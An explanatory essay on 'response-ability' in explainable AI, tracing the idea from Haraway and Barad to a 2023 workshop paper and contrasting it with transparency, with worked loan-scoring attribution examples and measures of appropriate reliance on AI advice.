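# Response-ability: the capacity of users to evaluate, question and respond to AI systems

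## What response-ability means and where the idea comes from

In AI research, response-ability is users' capacity to critically evaluate an AI system and respond to it. Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude introduced this sense of the term in a short workshop paper, *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI* (2023), which proposed that explanations of AI systems should foster this capacity in the people who receive them. They took the word from feminist theory of science, where Donna Haraway and Karen Barad had used it more broadly to mean the ability of any being, human or not, to respond to others, together with the work of making others able to respond.

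### A refused loan and a chatbot's summary

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this rule:

score = 0.04 × income in thousands − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in job − 1

In this invented example, the bank lends to applicants who score 0 or above. One applicant has an income of 30, one year in her job and two missed payments on file. Her score is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.7, so the bank refuses her. But both missed payments are errors. Without them, she would have scored 0.3 and got the loan. If the bank removed only one, she would score −0.2 and still be refused.

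The mistake is in the file, not the arithmetic. The applicant is best placed to notice it but may never see the file.

In another invented example, a worker asks a chatbot to summarize a long report and gets back a page of confident prose. Nobody has scored the worker or made a decision about them, but if the summary gets the main finding wrong, the worker may pass the mistake on to colleagues. Unlike the applicant, the worker has the original document and can type a follow-up question, though they may lack the time or any reason to be suspicious.

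A *user* is a person who works with an AI system or reads its outputs. The worker and the loan officer who sees −0.7 on a screen are both users. The applicant is a *decision subject*, someone an AI system helps make a decision about, whether or not she uses the system. She might never learn that a score existed.

*Explainable AI*, or XAI, is research and methods meant to make the behavior of AI systems understandable to people. For the loan, an explanation could be just the four numbers in the sum above, which show the officer that missed payments lowered this applicant's total by a full point. *Human-centered XAI* is the part of the field that starts from the people who receive explanations and their setting. Klumbytė and colleagues, who wrote for a workshop in this area, cite earlier work in it that separates novice users, data experts and AI experts, because these groups want explanations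 for different purposes and judge them by different criteria. An engineer checking whether 0.5 is a sensible weight would probably need a different explanation from an applicant who wants to know why she didn't get a loan.

*Transparency* means making the workings, data or reasons of a system visible to those outside it. A system can make one of these visible without the others. The bank could publish its rule, including its weights, but keep the applicant's file closed. She could then work out that she should have scored 0.3, and therefore that something had gone wrong, but she would have to guess what.

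### Knowledge from somewhere

The idea of response-ability is older than the hyphenated term. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) joined a debate among feminists over whether scientific objectivity was worth keeping. Haraway, a biologist who became a theorist of science, had helped to show how people construct scientific claims under particular historical conditions, but she had grown nervous about where this led. Feminists wanted to be able to say that one account of the world is better than another, and they would have no basis for saying so if every claim were only a move in a power game.

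Haraway's answer was that all seeing happens from somewhere. A human eye, an insect's compound eye and the camera on a spy satellite each organize the world in a specific and partial way. She called the pretense of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". She thought relativism was a version of the same trick, since a person who claims to stand everywhere equally is no easier to locate than one who claims to stand nowhere. Her alternative was *situated knowledge*, which is partial knowledge made from a particular position that its holders can name and answer for.

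Knowing where a claim comes from matters for response-ability because it tells people whom to question. When they can't tell where it comes from, nobody has to answer for it. Haraway defined irresponsible knowledge claims as those "unable to be called into account", and she wrote that situated knowledge lets people become "answerable for what we learn how to see". For example, somebody at the bank chose to deduct half a point for each missed payment, and somebody, or a data feed that somebody set up, recorded two of them on the applicant's file. Her score of −0.7 can seem to come from nowhere, but if she knows about these decisions, she has someone to ask about it.

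*Standpoint theory* is a closely related idea. Its proponents, among them Sandra Harding and Patricia Hill Collins, hold that people make knowledge from social positions, and that inquiry aiming at justice should give priority to the positions of marginalized people. Haraway shared this preference because she thought people in those positions have a decent chance of seeing through the god trick. But she did not think seeing from below came naturally to anyone, and she denied that such standpoints were "innocent" or exempt from criticism. Later summaries tend to leave out this reservation. The applicant knows something about her payments that the bank does not, which is a good reason for the bank to check, but other refused applicants may be wrong about their own records.

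### What the hyphen adds

Responsibility in the ordinary sense is about duty and blame. Barad, who has a doctorate in theoretical particle physics and went on to teach feminist studies and philosophy, wanted to use the word differently. In *Intra-actions*, a 2012 interview with Kleinman for the magazine *Mousse*, Barad said that responsibility is about "inviting, welcoming, and enabling the response of the Other", rather than giving the right response. Hyphenating the word emphasizes the ability to respond, which raises the questions of whether the other party could respond at all and who made that possible or impossible.

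Barad went on to say in the interview that the questions people ask limit the responses they can get, and that this makes questioners accountable for the history behind their questions. Even if the bank has an appeal form, it might accept only two grounds for appeal, a change of income or a change of job. If the applicant has had neither, whoever designed the form has already ruled out her response, probably without meaning to.

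*Introduction. Ethics of Engagement in Research Practices* also distinguishes response-ability from responsibility. For care ethicists, responsibility means acting on a need for care after someone has identified it. Response-ability includes inviting and enabling a response that suits the particular situation. A bank clerk who corrects a file after a complaint is taking responsibility in this sense, while making sure that people can complain is closer to response-ability.

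Barad's usage is based on a theory called *agential realism*, which Barad set out in the 2007 book *Meeting the Universe Halfway*. In this theory, things acquire definite boundaries and properties only inside their relations. Barad calls this "intra-action" because "interaction" suggests the more common picture, in which separate things exist first and interact afterwards. The model is Niels Bohr's reading of quantum physics, in which the experimental apparatus helps determine whether physicists find a particle or a wave. The property belongs to the whole arrangement, not to the particle alone. Barad extends this idea about the nature of things well beyond physics, including to ethics.

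That is a big claim, but readers can follow the rest without accepting it. In *Intra-active Entanglements*, a conversation with Juelskjær and Schwennesen (2012), Barad rejected reading it as an analogy in which people behave like electrons. Response-ability needs only a fairly modest idea from agential realism, that the ability to respond depends on the arrangement a person is in and not only on the person. Those who help to make the arrangement therefore share responsibility for it. *Haraway's ecofeminism revisited* quotes the 2007 book on this point, that people owe accountability for the living relations "of which we are part". One can reach the same conclusion without physics, because even an articulate person with an excellent case cannot reply to a letter that the bank never sent.

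The other party can also be something that isn't alive, such as a text. Barad told Juelskjær and Schwennesen that a reader should give a text "response-able" attention, meaning attention that enables response. The reader does this by working with the details of the text instead of attacking a caricature of it. Barad also distinguished responsibility from any "calculable system of accounting", so this idea of responsibility differs from a lending rule with four terms.

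The clearest case comes from microbiology. Astrid Schrader, a former student of Haraway's, studied the dispute over *Pfiesteria piscicida*, a microorganism that thrives in nutrient-overloaded waters and that some researchers blamed for massive fish kills in estuaries of the US mid-Atlantic. After nearly two decades of work, scientists had not settled whether it was the cause, and laboratories had published findings that seemed incompatible. Barad, in *On Touching*, credits Schrader with showing that the findings could be reconciled by looking at how far, and in what way, each laboratory's practices let the organism respond. A microbe in a tank can respond only in ways that the conditions in the tank allow, so two teams with different set-ups can honestly report results that contradict each other.

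Schrader was analyzing a controversy, so the argument is about how to interpret other people's experiments and isn't based on a new fish test. It is still useful because it treats response-ability as a feature of a practice, which people can build into a procedure or leave out. It also allows for different kinds and degrees of response-ability, so one procedure can have more of it than another.

### Lab animals and squid

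In *When Species Meet*, Haraway (2008) applied response-ability to animals in laboratories and credited Barad for the theory. Her chapter on the subject starts from Baba Joseph, a character in a children's novel by Nancy Farmer. He looks after guinea pigs in a Zimbabwean lab where researchers expose them to biting tsetse flies. He puts his own arm into a fly cage to learn what the guinea pigs are suffering, but he doesn't free them, and the research continues.

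Haraway accepted that some experiments on animals are justified, including some that kill, and she did not want to free lab animals as a general rule. But she objected to treating the matter as settled once the pain had been weighed against the benefit. She wrote that if a lab becomes a scene of calculation only, someone should shut it down. Western philosophers had mostly held that humans respond while animals only react. Following Jacques Derrida, Haraway rejected this and held that animals in labs are response-able in the same sense as people are. She thought this capacity takes shape only in relationships that run in more than one direction, though she did not expect it to look the same on each side. She also said plainly that the animals are unfree and that people and animals do not share the pain equally.

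By the time Kenney interviewed her in December 2013, Haraway was using the word for the way beings make one another capable of responding. She called it "irreducibly collective", and on this account a person cannot have response-ability alone. She said she was thinking with Schrader, Barad and the philosopher Vinciane Despret.

Haraway (2016), in *Staying with the Trouble*, illustrates this idea with the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The squid hunts at night, and glowing bacteria in a pouch on its underside hide its outline from the prey below. A young squid grows the proper structures for housing the bacteria only if the right bacteria infect it in the right spot at the right time. The adult's ability to hide therefore comes from an encounter, and studying an uninfected squid would not reveal it. Haraway generalizes that living beings "do not precede their relatings". Haraway opens the book by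 saying that the task for all living beings is to become capable, "with each other", of response.

She put it much more simply in a 2017 interview with The Brooklyn Rail, where she said that people living in violent times must cultivate "the capacities to respond", which she called response-ability. Of her formulations, this is probably the closest to how the computer scientists used the word.

### The 2023 definition

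Klumbytė and colleagues define response-ability as users' capacity to "critically evaluate and respond to AI systems", and they want designers of explanations to foster it. They presented their paper at a workshop on human-centered explainable AI (XAI), part of the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in Hamburg in April 2023. The paper also sets out feminist principles for XAI and some implications for design.

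Response-ability is an ability that users have or lack, but the definition also includes questions that designers have to ask themselves. These are easy to miss because they appear in a box apart from the main text. The first is which communities, user groups and kinds of bodies XAI researchers and designers are accountable to. The second is how designers can give these people more possibilities to respond, critically and constructively, when they deal with AI.

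The loan example shows why both the capacity of users and the question to designers are needed. Read strictly, "users" includes the loan officer but not the applicant, who never touches the system. The applicant is included when the designers of the scoring system ask whom they answer to, because naming only the loan officer would be an incomplete answer.

Klumbytė and colleagues call their proposal a sketch, and they did not build a system or test any explanations on people. They end with open questions, including whether anyone can turn this kind of feminist perspective into concrete methods and whether those methods would work in other situations. They are inclined to resist scaling up and to work case by case. The paper is therefore good evidence of what the term means, but it provides no evidence that people can acquire the capacity or that explanations help them do so.

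### From a relation to an ability

For Haraway and Barad, many beings shared response-ability, including guinea pigs and microbes, but in the 2023 definition it belongs to people who use AI. Barad's responsible party makes room for someone else to respond, whereas in the 2023 definition users respond and designers make room for them. The phrase "critically evaluate" also brings back the idea of a right response, which Barad had pushed aside, because evaluating an output includes asking whether it is correct.

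Klumbytė and colleagues cite Haraway's 1988 essay, Barad's 2007 book and the *Mousse* interview when they introduce the word "response-ability". Their references include none of Haraway's later books, in which she writes about animals and develops the collective side of the idea most strongly.

A follower of Barad could reasonably object that the new version brings back what agential realism set out to remove, a self-contained individual with a capacity inside. The objection has some merit. If response-ability becomes a skill in the user's head, then a user who fails to catch an error lacks the skill, and the remedy is a training course. But this reading leaves out what the applicant needs. She already knows, without training, that she paid on time. She needs to see her file and have somebody at the bank who is obliged to listen. The second side of the definition accounts for such needs,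 so it seems fairer to read the 2023 capacity as one that people have in a setting and can gain or lose when the setting changes.

Narrowing the idea also made it easier to study by experiment. Barad describes a relation that is already part of the world's becoming, which would be hard to test. An experiment can more easily test whether loan officers notice a wrong score, or whether office workers catch a false sentence in a summary. Researchers have run many studies of this sort, mostly without using the word "response-ability".

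Connecting those studies with the definition requires dividing the capacity into parts, which Klumbytė and colleagues do not do in any detail. "Critically evaluate" covers two activities. *Judging* is deciding whether an output is right, such as whether −0.7 is the score this applicant should have, or whether the summary matches the report. *Questioning* is trying to find out what an output is based on, as when the officer asks which records the two missed payments come from, or the worker asks the chatbot where in the report a claim appears. "Respond" covers two more. *Contesting* is challenging a decision and getting someone to review it. The applicant badly needs to do this, but the worker does not, because nobody has made a decision about the worker. *Acting* is what people do about the output in the end. The worker can correct the summary or throw it away. The applicant can have her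 file corrected and apply again, but she needs both errors fixed, since correcting only one still leaves her score at −0.2.

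## How response-ability differs from transparency

People who worry about an AI system usually ask its operators to make it transparent, so that outsiders can find its mistakes and object to them. Supporters of response-ability share the worry but care more about what people can do with what they learn, because someone can see much of how a system works and still have no way to respond to it.

### The case for seeing inside

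The value of transparency is easiest to see where it is missing. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support of designated terrorist groups and revoking the visas of students the tool flags. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* cites reports of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The government showed these students no evidence or grounds and didn't explain how it was using the tool, so a student whose post the tool had misread would have had nothing to argue against.

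People need some transparency to challenge AI systems. The political theorist Pamuk thinks transparency falls well short of what citizens need, but grants that it lets outsiders criticize decisions, helps engineers find errors and makes appeals easier. The claim that it increases trust is probably the weakest argument for it. Pamuk cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that public distrust grew in the years when governments pursued transparency hardest. This suggests that openness does not quickly restore trust, though it doesn't show that openness caused the distrust.

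Seeing both the rule and her file would give the refused loan applicant nearly all she needs, since she could find the false records herself. Publishing a rule also takes little work. The bank does it once, and then a consumer group or a journalist can check it for thousands of applicants who would never read it themselves.

### What an attribution shows the applicant

Organizations rarely hand over the whole rule and the file, though. A more common kind of disclosure is a *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives how much each input contributed to an output. The contributions only make sense relative to a starting point, so suppose that the bank compares her with its average applicant, who has an income of 40, no missed payments and five years in the job. That person scores 1.6 − 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.1. She scored −0.7, which is 1.8 lower. To divide up the gap, the bank replaces the average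 applicant's values with hers, one at a time:

- income: 0.04 × (30 − 40) = −0.4
- missed payments: −0.5 × (2 − 0) = −1.0
- years in job: 0.1 × (1 − 5) = −0.4

The three contributions add up to −1.8, as they should. Because this rule is a sum, the bank can make the replacements in any order. Order would matter in a model that, for example, penalized missed payments more heavily at low incomes. SHAP, one of the best-known attribution methods, handles this by averaging over all possible orders.

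This explanation is correct. Missed payments counted most against the applicant, and if she knows she paid on time, that is a useful hint. But the attribution doesn't show that the record is false. The calculation takes the 2 as given, and the result would be the same −1.0 if she really had missed two payments. A better attribution method wouldn't help, because the error was in the file before the model used it. To find the error, somebody has to compare the file with what happened, for instance by checking her bank statements.

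Large neural networks add another difficulty, since nobody can read their weights the way one can read the loan rule. Engineers often build a simpler *surrogate model* that imitates the original, at least for cases close to the one they want to explain. Pamuk points out that whoever builds the surrogate decides which parts of the original to represent closely, and can hide things that way. Pamuk also thinks this kind of disclosure gives people too much technical detail and too little of the explanation that a layperson needs to interpret it.

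Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, describe a case similar to that of the worker with the summary. In February 2023 they asked ChatGPT to summarize a paper they had written. The summary read well, but it had the wrong authors and publication details. It also included three dimensions in their framework (social, technical and cultural) when there were only the first two, and Ehsan nearly missed this mistake.

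Ehsan caught the errors because he knew the paper, and he and Riedl doubt that looking inside the model would have helped. They ask what a high-school student who uses ChatGPT for homework could do with knowing what makes neuron 2142 activate. They also complain that the big commercial models run on servers that outsiders can't inspect. This is less true of models whose developers release the weights, but the raw numbers would still mean nothing to most people.

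### The four principles of the 2023 paper

Klumbytė and colleagues set out four principles for explanations, all of which shift attention from the model to the people around it.

One view is that explainable AI should aim at justice and equity. Its proponents argue that technology always reflects somebody's values, so designers can't claim to be neutral. They want explanations to help gradually reduce inequality, not just point it out. Accurately attributing a decision to an applicant's poverty would not be enough to meet this standard.

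They also ask designers to pay attention to power, and they suggest questions for doing so. Who are the explanations meant to benefit, and whose perspective do they reflect? Who will find them accessible and useful? What do they leave unexplained? The loan attribution does badly on these questions because it is mostly useful to the bank's staff, takes the bank's records as given, and leaves out where those records came from, which is what the applicant needs to know.

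The third principle, which is the most open to dispute, challenges "universalist" and "rationalist" forms of explanation. Klumbytė and colleagues argue that Western ideas of rationality are culturally specific, and that people have long used the label "less rational" to demean women, racialized people and others. That history is real, but the applicant's best argument is a traditional one. Her correct score is 0.3, which is above 0, so the bank should lend to her. She would be worse off if anyone treated that reasoning as just one cultural style. The principle doesn't require this, because Klumbytė and colleagues write that purely cognitive explanations are not enough, which leaves room for her reasoning alongside other kinds of explanation.

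The last principle is to center marginalized perspectives by involving marginalized people in design and building explanations that benefit them. Klumbytė and colleagues introduce response-ability under this principle, so their standard for a good explanation depends on who benefits from it. If a new explanation screen made loan officers much better at spotting errors but did nothing for refused applicants, the average ability to spot errors would rise, but it would be hard to call the screen a success by that standard.

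The word "intersectional" in their title adds the idea that social positions overlap and can combine to produce a disadvantage that no single one explains. For example, the bank's term for years in a job might do little harm to women or migrants in general, but much more harm to migrant women who have restarted their careers twice, once after moving and once after having children. A designer who checked each group separately could miss this.

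They draw implications for design from the principles. From the start of a project, designers should work in a diverse team to study the goals of an explanation and the power relations in the particular setting where people will use it. They should let affected people take part in designing explanations, make the explanations interactive, and try forms other than text and numbers.

The most useful implication for the applicant is that designers should explain the wider system and its rationale as well as the model. To do that, they have to decide what counts as part of the system. If they include only the bank's scoring rule, their explanations won't cover the false record of missed payments. If they also include the data feed that supplied it, they have to show where each record came from.

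So response-ability doesn't always call for less transparency. The applicant needs more transparency about her file than the attribution gives her, but more detail about the model would be of little use to her.

### Where explanations come from

Klumbytė and Draude, two of the three authors, went further in a later paper, *Matters of Explanation* (2025). They question four assumptions that they think most work on explainable AI shares, and offer a replacement for each. They don't use the word "response-ability" there, and they don't deny that the old assumptions are useful.

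| Assumption | Replacement |
|---|---|
| A system has an internal logic, which people can at least try to explain. | That logic is tied to particular settings through the system's hardware and software, and these ties need explaining too. |
| Explainability is a property of the system, which can have more or less of it. | Explainability emerges in interaction, often among several people in a physical place. |
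| Understanding is a property of the user, who can acquire a measurable amount of it. | Understanding is a process, and it also emerges in interaction. |
| Explanation and understanding are matters of reasoning. | Thinking also involves the body and its surroundings. |

Their evidence comes from their own experience, including a workshop where they helped build a cardboard pinball machine that models how randomly a language model picks its next word. They report that building it deepened their understanding of the subject. That is believable, but they are researchers in the field describing their own learning, and they say these examples are not full case studies.

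Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, apply Barad's agential realism to explainable AI, again without using the word "response-ability". They reject the assumptions that the thing to explain already exists within the model, that people can discover and access at least some of it, and that the person doing the explaining and their tools have a negligible effect on what they find. On their account, an interpretation emerges when a model, a person, a tool and a context come together.

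To test this with the loan rule, suppose the bank replaces its average applicant with a typical customer of a branch in a richer district, who has an income of 60, one missed payment and five years in the job. This customer scores 2.4 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.4.

| Contribution to the applicant's score | Compared with the average applicant (1.1) | Compared with the richer customer (1.4) |
|---|---|---|
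| Income | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Missed payments | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Years in job | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Resulting score | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Income now comes first, although the rule, the applicant and her score haven't changed and both columns are arithmetically correct. The ranking comes from the bank's choice of whom to compare her with, not from the model. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) discusses this dependence in Integrated Gradients, a method that explains an input only relative to a reference point, and adds that explanations of a model's decision are almost never unique. SHAP also needs something to compare with, although Morreale and colleagues observe that it has a reputation for giving the one correct division of credit, because it is supposedly the only method that satisfies a certain list of axioms.

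However, the weights are in the model. The bank deducts 0.5 for each missed payment, regardless of who examines the model or which tool they use. In this small case, people find part of the explanation in the model and construct the rest, so the general claim of Morreale and colleagues seems too strong.

Morreale and colleagues have better evidence when they turn to large networks. Researchers who traced the internal workings of a language model had grouped several of its features under the label "Michael Jordan", but Morreale and colleagues show that some of those features respond more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to Jordan. They see the label as something people imposed on the network. A defender of the older view could answer that we know the label is loose only because there is a fact about what the features respond to, and somebody checked it. That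 seems right, but it doesn't help people who see only the label, and most people who receive an explanation are in that position.

Morreale and colleagues also draw on the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, who holds that human and machine abstractions have no common measure, so opening a black box might reveal nothing that people could translate. This can't be true of every model, since anyone can follow the loan rule. Whether it is true of some parts of a large network is an open empirical question. Morreale and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is mainly conceptual and that they have not tested it in use.

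If understanding forms during use, designers have a reason to support it over time rather than rely on a single explanation. Nicenboim and colleagues (2022), in *From explanations to shared understandings of AI*, propose "shared understandings", which people and artificial agents build together in everyday life. They describe these as situated, dynamic and performative, meaning roughly that they belong to a particular setting, change over time and develop through action. One of their strategies for designers is to expose an AI system's failures. A worker who has caught a chatbot inventing a source a few times, in documents she knows well, has probably learned more about when to check its summaries than she could from a diagram of the network.

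### Seeing without being able to act

The best-known critique of transparency, Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), doesn't depend on Barad. Ananny and Crawford argued that the transparency ideal rests on the assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to know it. They also argued that transparency does little against power when the people who look cannot sanction anyone, and that a model cannot be transparent by itself because what anyone learns from it depends on the people and circumstances around it.

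In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue that no one will hold an algorithm to account unless it has a critical audience. They support this with fieldwork on models in government and industry. One of these models was the 2050 Calculator, an energy and emissions model that the UK government released as open source so that anybody could examine it. Its developers noticed that very few people read the documentation. They also felt that the model's openness made people less likely to contest its results. People may have assumed that somebody else had checked it.

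This is the developers' impression of one model, and there was no closed version to compare it with. Still, if they were right, publishing a model can reduce the scrutiny it gets.

Even people who want to evaluate a model may struggle to do so. Kemper and Kolkman interviewed a developer of Pensim2, a British government pensions model, who worked with its equations but had "no idea" how colleagues had derived the parameters. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed Pensim2, had the right expertise because it used a similar model, but this also made it unlikely to question the whole approach. Models also change quickly, so a version may be out of use by the time a reviewer finishes checking it. Some of this has become easier since 2019 because people can now ask a chatbot to go through a model's documentation, but they still have to want to do this and have to check the chatbot's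 answers.

Pamuk mainly objects that transparency makes the public dependent on experts. Experts have to select, translate and simplify the technical information, and governments often hire them from the same companies that build the systems. They can then shape what officials and citizens believe. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has been unusually open about its Family Screening Tool, which gives call screeners a risk score for children referred to child welfare services. The county released much of its data and its methods, and commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study. Researchers using this material reached conflicting conclusions about whether the tool is biased against Black or poor families. Pamuk complains that county officials never defended the choices behind the tool in a public forum where the families most affected could take part.

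Pamuk would rather have governments give *system-level justifications*, in which officials defend what a system is for, what it optimizes and who gains and loses from it. The example of this working comes from 2020, when the pandemic forced the UK to cancel its A-level exams and it used an algorithm to assign grades instead. Almost 40 percent of students received lower grades than they expected, and strong students at large state schools lost the most. Once the government explained how its wish to limit grade inflation had shaped the design, the public could trace the unfairness to particular choices. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the top civil servant at the education department resigned.

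A defender of transparency can fairly count this case in its favor, because the government made its reasons visible, which is a form of transparency. Pamuk objects to technical disclosure without reasons. People already depend on experts such as doctors and lawyers, and this is tolerable when they can choose one who works for them. A tenants' union that hires its own statistician is in a much better position than a tenant who has to take the vendor's word. Pamuk doesn't recommend abandoning transparency, and concedes that it may increase people's power to contest decisions, especially if the alternative is total opacity.

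Transparency can also limit experts' judgment. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen argues that experts often see things that others don't, and that they can't use this understanding when the public demands that they act only on principles they can state publicly. He accepts that experts who work out of sight can cheat or act on their biases. For example, a loan officer who knows that a local factory always pays its wages late in January might rightly ignore a worker's late payment that month, but she would have trouble putting this into a published policy. Explaining her decision only to the applicant would probably constrain her judgment less, and it would still give the applicant something to respond to.

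### Can the applicant still prove the bank wrong?

If every explanation is one of several possible readings, a bank might dismiss any applicant's complaint by saying that she has her reading and the bank has its own. This would be a bad result for a theory meant to help her.

It doesn't follow, at least when the mistake is in the record. With the correct value, zero missed payments, the comparison with the average applicant gives contributions of −0.4, 0 and −0.4, which take the score from 1.1 to 0.3. The comparison with the richer customer gives −1.2, +0.5 and −0.4, which take it from 1.4 to 0.3. The two comparisons still differ on what mattered most, but they give the same corrected score, which is high enough for her to get the loan. Whether she paid on time isn't a matter of interpretation either, because her bank statements will show it.

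Klumbytė and colleagues follow Haraway in rejecting relativism, and they write that situated knowledge offers "a more grounded notion of truth". So the applicant can still ask whoever reported the two missed payments for proof.

Morreale and colleagues argue that an explanation gains credibility when different methods repeatedly converge on it. This is sensible advice, but agreement doesn't protect against an error that all the methods share. It wouldn't have helped her, because both comparisons lead to the conclusion that missed payments lowered her score, and both rely on the same false file.

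Having several possible explanations creates a practical danger because the bank chooses which one to give. Mattioli and colleagues warn of "fairwashed" explanations, which make a system look fairer than it is. A bank that didn't want questions about its records could compare the applicant with the richer customer and truthfully tell her that the main factor was her income. She knows that her income is low, so she would probably go home without asking about her payments.

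One remedy is to require more than one explanation. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) describes a procedure in which the designer identifies what one explanation leaves unspecified and then looks for a second to fill the gap. The second should add new information at a different level of detail, but share enough context with the first that a user can combine them. For the applicant, a list of the two payments, with their dates and the name of whoever reported them, would probably complement an attribution better than another attribution would.

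It is harder to prove that the rule itself is unfair. Compared with the average applicant, she loses 0.4 for being new in her job, and a bank statement can't show whether she should. People with different values will disagree about whether this is fair, even if the bank discloses more. Pamuk accepts this for public systems and thinks citizens should settle the standards politically. A private bank owes the public less, but it could at least explain why it counts years in a job and how this affects different groups of applicants.

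### Measurement and scale

Klumbytė and Draude are wary of treating a user's understanding as a measurable quantity. If response-ability were equally hard to measure, nobody could tell whether a design had improved it, and a company could claim to foster it without doing anything.

Responding produces observable evidence in a way that understanding doesn't. Suppose researchers made up 200 loan files, each with one false record, and assigned them to 200 volunteers who knew the true facts. Half the volunteers would get only an attribution. The other half would also get the file and the name of a clerk who has to reply. The researchers could then count how many false records each group got corrected. They would be measuring the arrangement rather than anyone's understanding, as the theory recommends. A follower of Barad would add that the result is specific to that arrangement and might not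 hold at another bank, and most experimenters would say the same about their own studies.

Ehsan and Riedl propose a related measure, *actionability*, which is what a user can do with the information in an explanation, such as change an input, contest a decision or learn when to use a system. They report that many deployed explanation systems have had no measurable effect on their users, in some cases because people could already guess the information or had no use for it. Actionability is a better target than how clear people say an explanation is. It could still mislead researchers if they counted users' options but ignored the results, because an appeal form that nobody reads would count as an option.

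The principle about justice is harder to test. Researchers could compare how often different groups get errors corrected, but it would take years to find out whether explanations help reduce inequality in general, and many other factors affect it too.

Scale is the more serious problem. Klumbytė and colleagues, who prefer to work case by case, wonder whether commercial systems could adopt their approach. Klumbytė and Draude admit that designing an interaction for each setting is difficult. A large bank makes too many decisions to hold a design workshop about each one, and a chatbot company doesn't know what most of its users are doing.

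Still, not everything Klumbytė and colleagues want has to happen for each decision. A bank can give all its applicants access to their files with one piece of software. Human review costs more, but the cost depends on the number of disputes. If the bank scores 100,000 applicants a year and 2 percent of them dispute a record, its staff have 2,000 cases to review, which is expensive but not unreasonable. Working out with a particular community what it needs explained, and how, is harder to scale. A bank could do that in a few places and apply what it learned elsewhere, though the researchers would want it to check that the lessons still fit.

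Transparency is easier to scale, because publishing a rule takes the same work whether ten people read it or ten million. But most people won't read it, so in practice they rely on journalists, researchers and campaigners to read it for them, which brings back the dependence on experts that Pamuk objects to. That dependence is probably acceptable if otherwise nobody would read the rule, provided that some of the experts answer to the people affected.

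### When people need transparency, and when it falls short

How much transparency people need depends on who holds the evidence. A worker who has the original report can correct a chatbot's summary of it without knowing anything about the model, so making the model transparent would add little. An applicant to a bank can't start correcting errors in her file until the bank shows her what is in it, so she needs transparency about that record.

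People need a different kind of visibility to detect an unfair rule. Each A-level student who lost out could see their own grade, but the pattern appeared only when people compared results across schools. Even an honest explanation of one student's grade would not have revealed it.

Pamuk calls transparency "instrumental for accountability" in algorithmic systems but not enough. For example, the applicant can use the rule, the file and her bank statements to prove that she should have scored 0.3. But her score stays at −0.7 until somebody at the bank changes the 2 to a 0, and publishing the rule doesn't oblige anyone to do that.

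## Judging whether an AI output is right

Somebody at the bank has to notice that the 2 in the applicant's file is wrong before anybody can change it to a 0. The loan officer who sees −0.7 on her screen could suspect an error, check the record and then decide how far to rely on the score. A worker with a chatbot's summary goes through the same steps. Researchers have studied these steps for years, usually under the names reliance, trust or critical thinking rather than response-ability.

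### Suspecting, checking and relying

Readers usually become suspicious of an output when they notice a cue, such as a claim that clashes with what they know. The score of −0.7 provides hardly any cues, because it is ordinary for someone with two missed payments. People also scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier evidence cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). An officer who already thinks the applicant looks risky will therefore probably not check the reasoning behind the refusal.

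To check an output, people have to compare it with something else. Redoing a sum, for example, can confirm the arithmetic but not the figures that went into it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work at least once a week. Of these, 114 described comparing its output with outside sources, including a nurse who checked a ChatGPT-written pamphlet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 described checking the references the AI gave. Some people can't make the obvious comparison. A blind user, for example, can't look at a photograph to see whether a description matches it.

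Reliance is what people do, and it can differ from how much they trust the system. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still take the advice because it seems the best available. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports an experiment in which 26 people used an interface that set the claims in a language model's answers beside the evidence for them. They trusted the model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. Surveys of trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing reliance.

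### Two measures of appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means following an AI system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* is following it when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right.

The simplest way to measure these would be to count how often people agree with right and wrong advice. But an officer who agrees with a wrong refusal may have been about to refuse the loan anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get around this by having people decide twice, once before they see the advice and once after. They leave out cases where the first decision already matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. From the rest they calculate two ratios:

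- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to a correct AI.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who was right resists a wrong AI.

Suppose an officer judges 100 loan files and then sees the AI's recommendation for each. In 40 files, she is wrong at first and the AI is right. She switches to the AI's answer in 30 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75, and she underrelies on the AI in the other 10. In 20 files, she is right at first and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer in 8 of these, so her relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40, and she overrelies on the AI in the other 12. In the remaining 40 files, she and the AI agree from the start.

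Either number alone would be misleading, because an officer who always gave way to the AI would score 1 and 0, and one who always ignored it would score 0 and 1. This officer switched in 42 of her 60 disagreements, or 70 percent. If she had picked those 42 at random, she would have scored about 0.70 and 0.30. Random switching gives two numbers that add up to about 1, whatever the rate, so her total of 1.15 suggests a slight ability to tell good advice from bad.

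*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between losses from following the AI too often or too rarely and losses from failing to tell when the AI is the better judge. Its reanalysis of an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews found that people who knew the AI's accuracy could tell this better than people who saw a heatmap of influential words. Both groups lost about the same amount from following the AI too often or too rarely.

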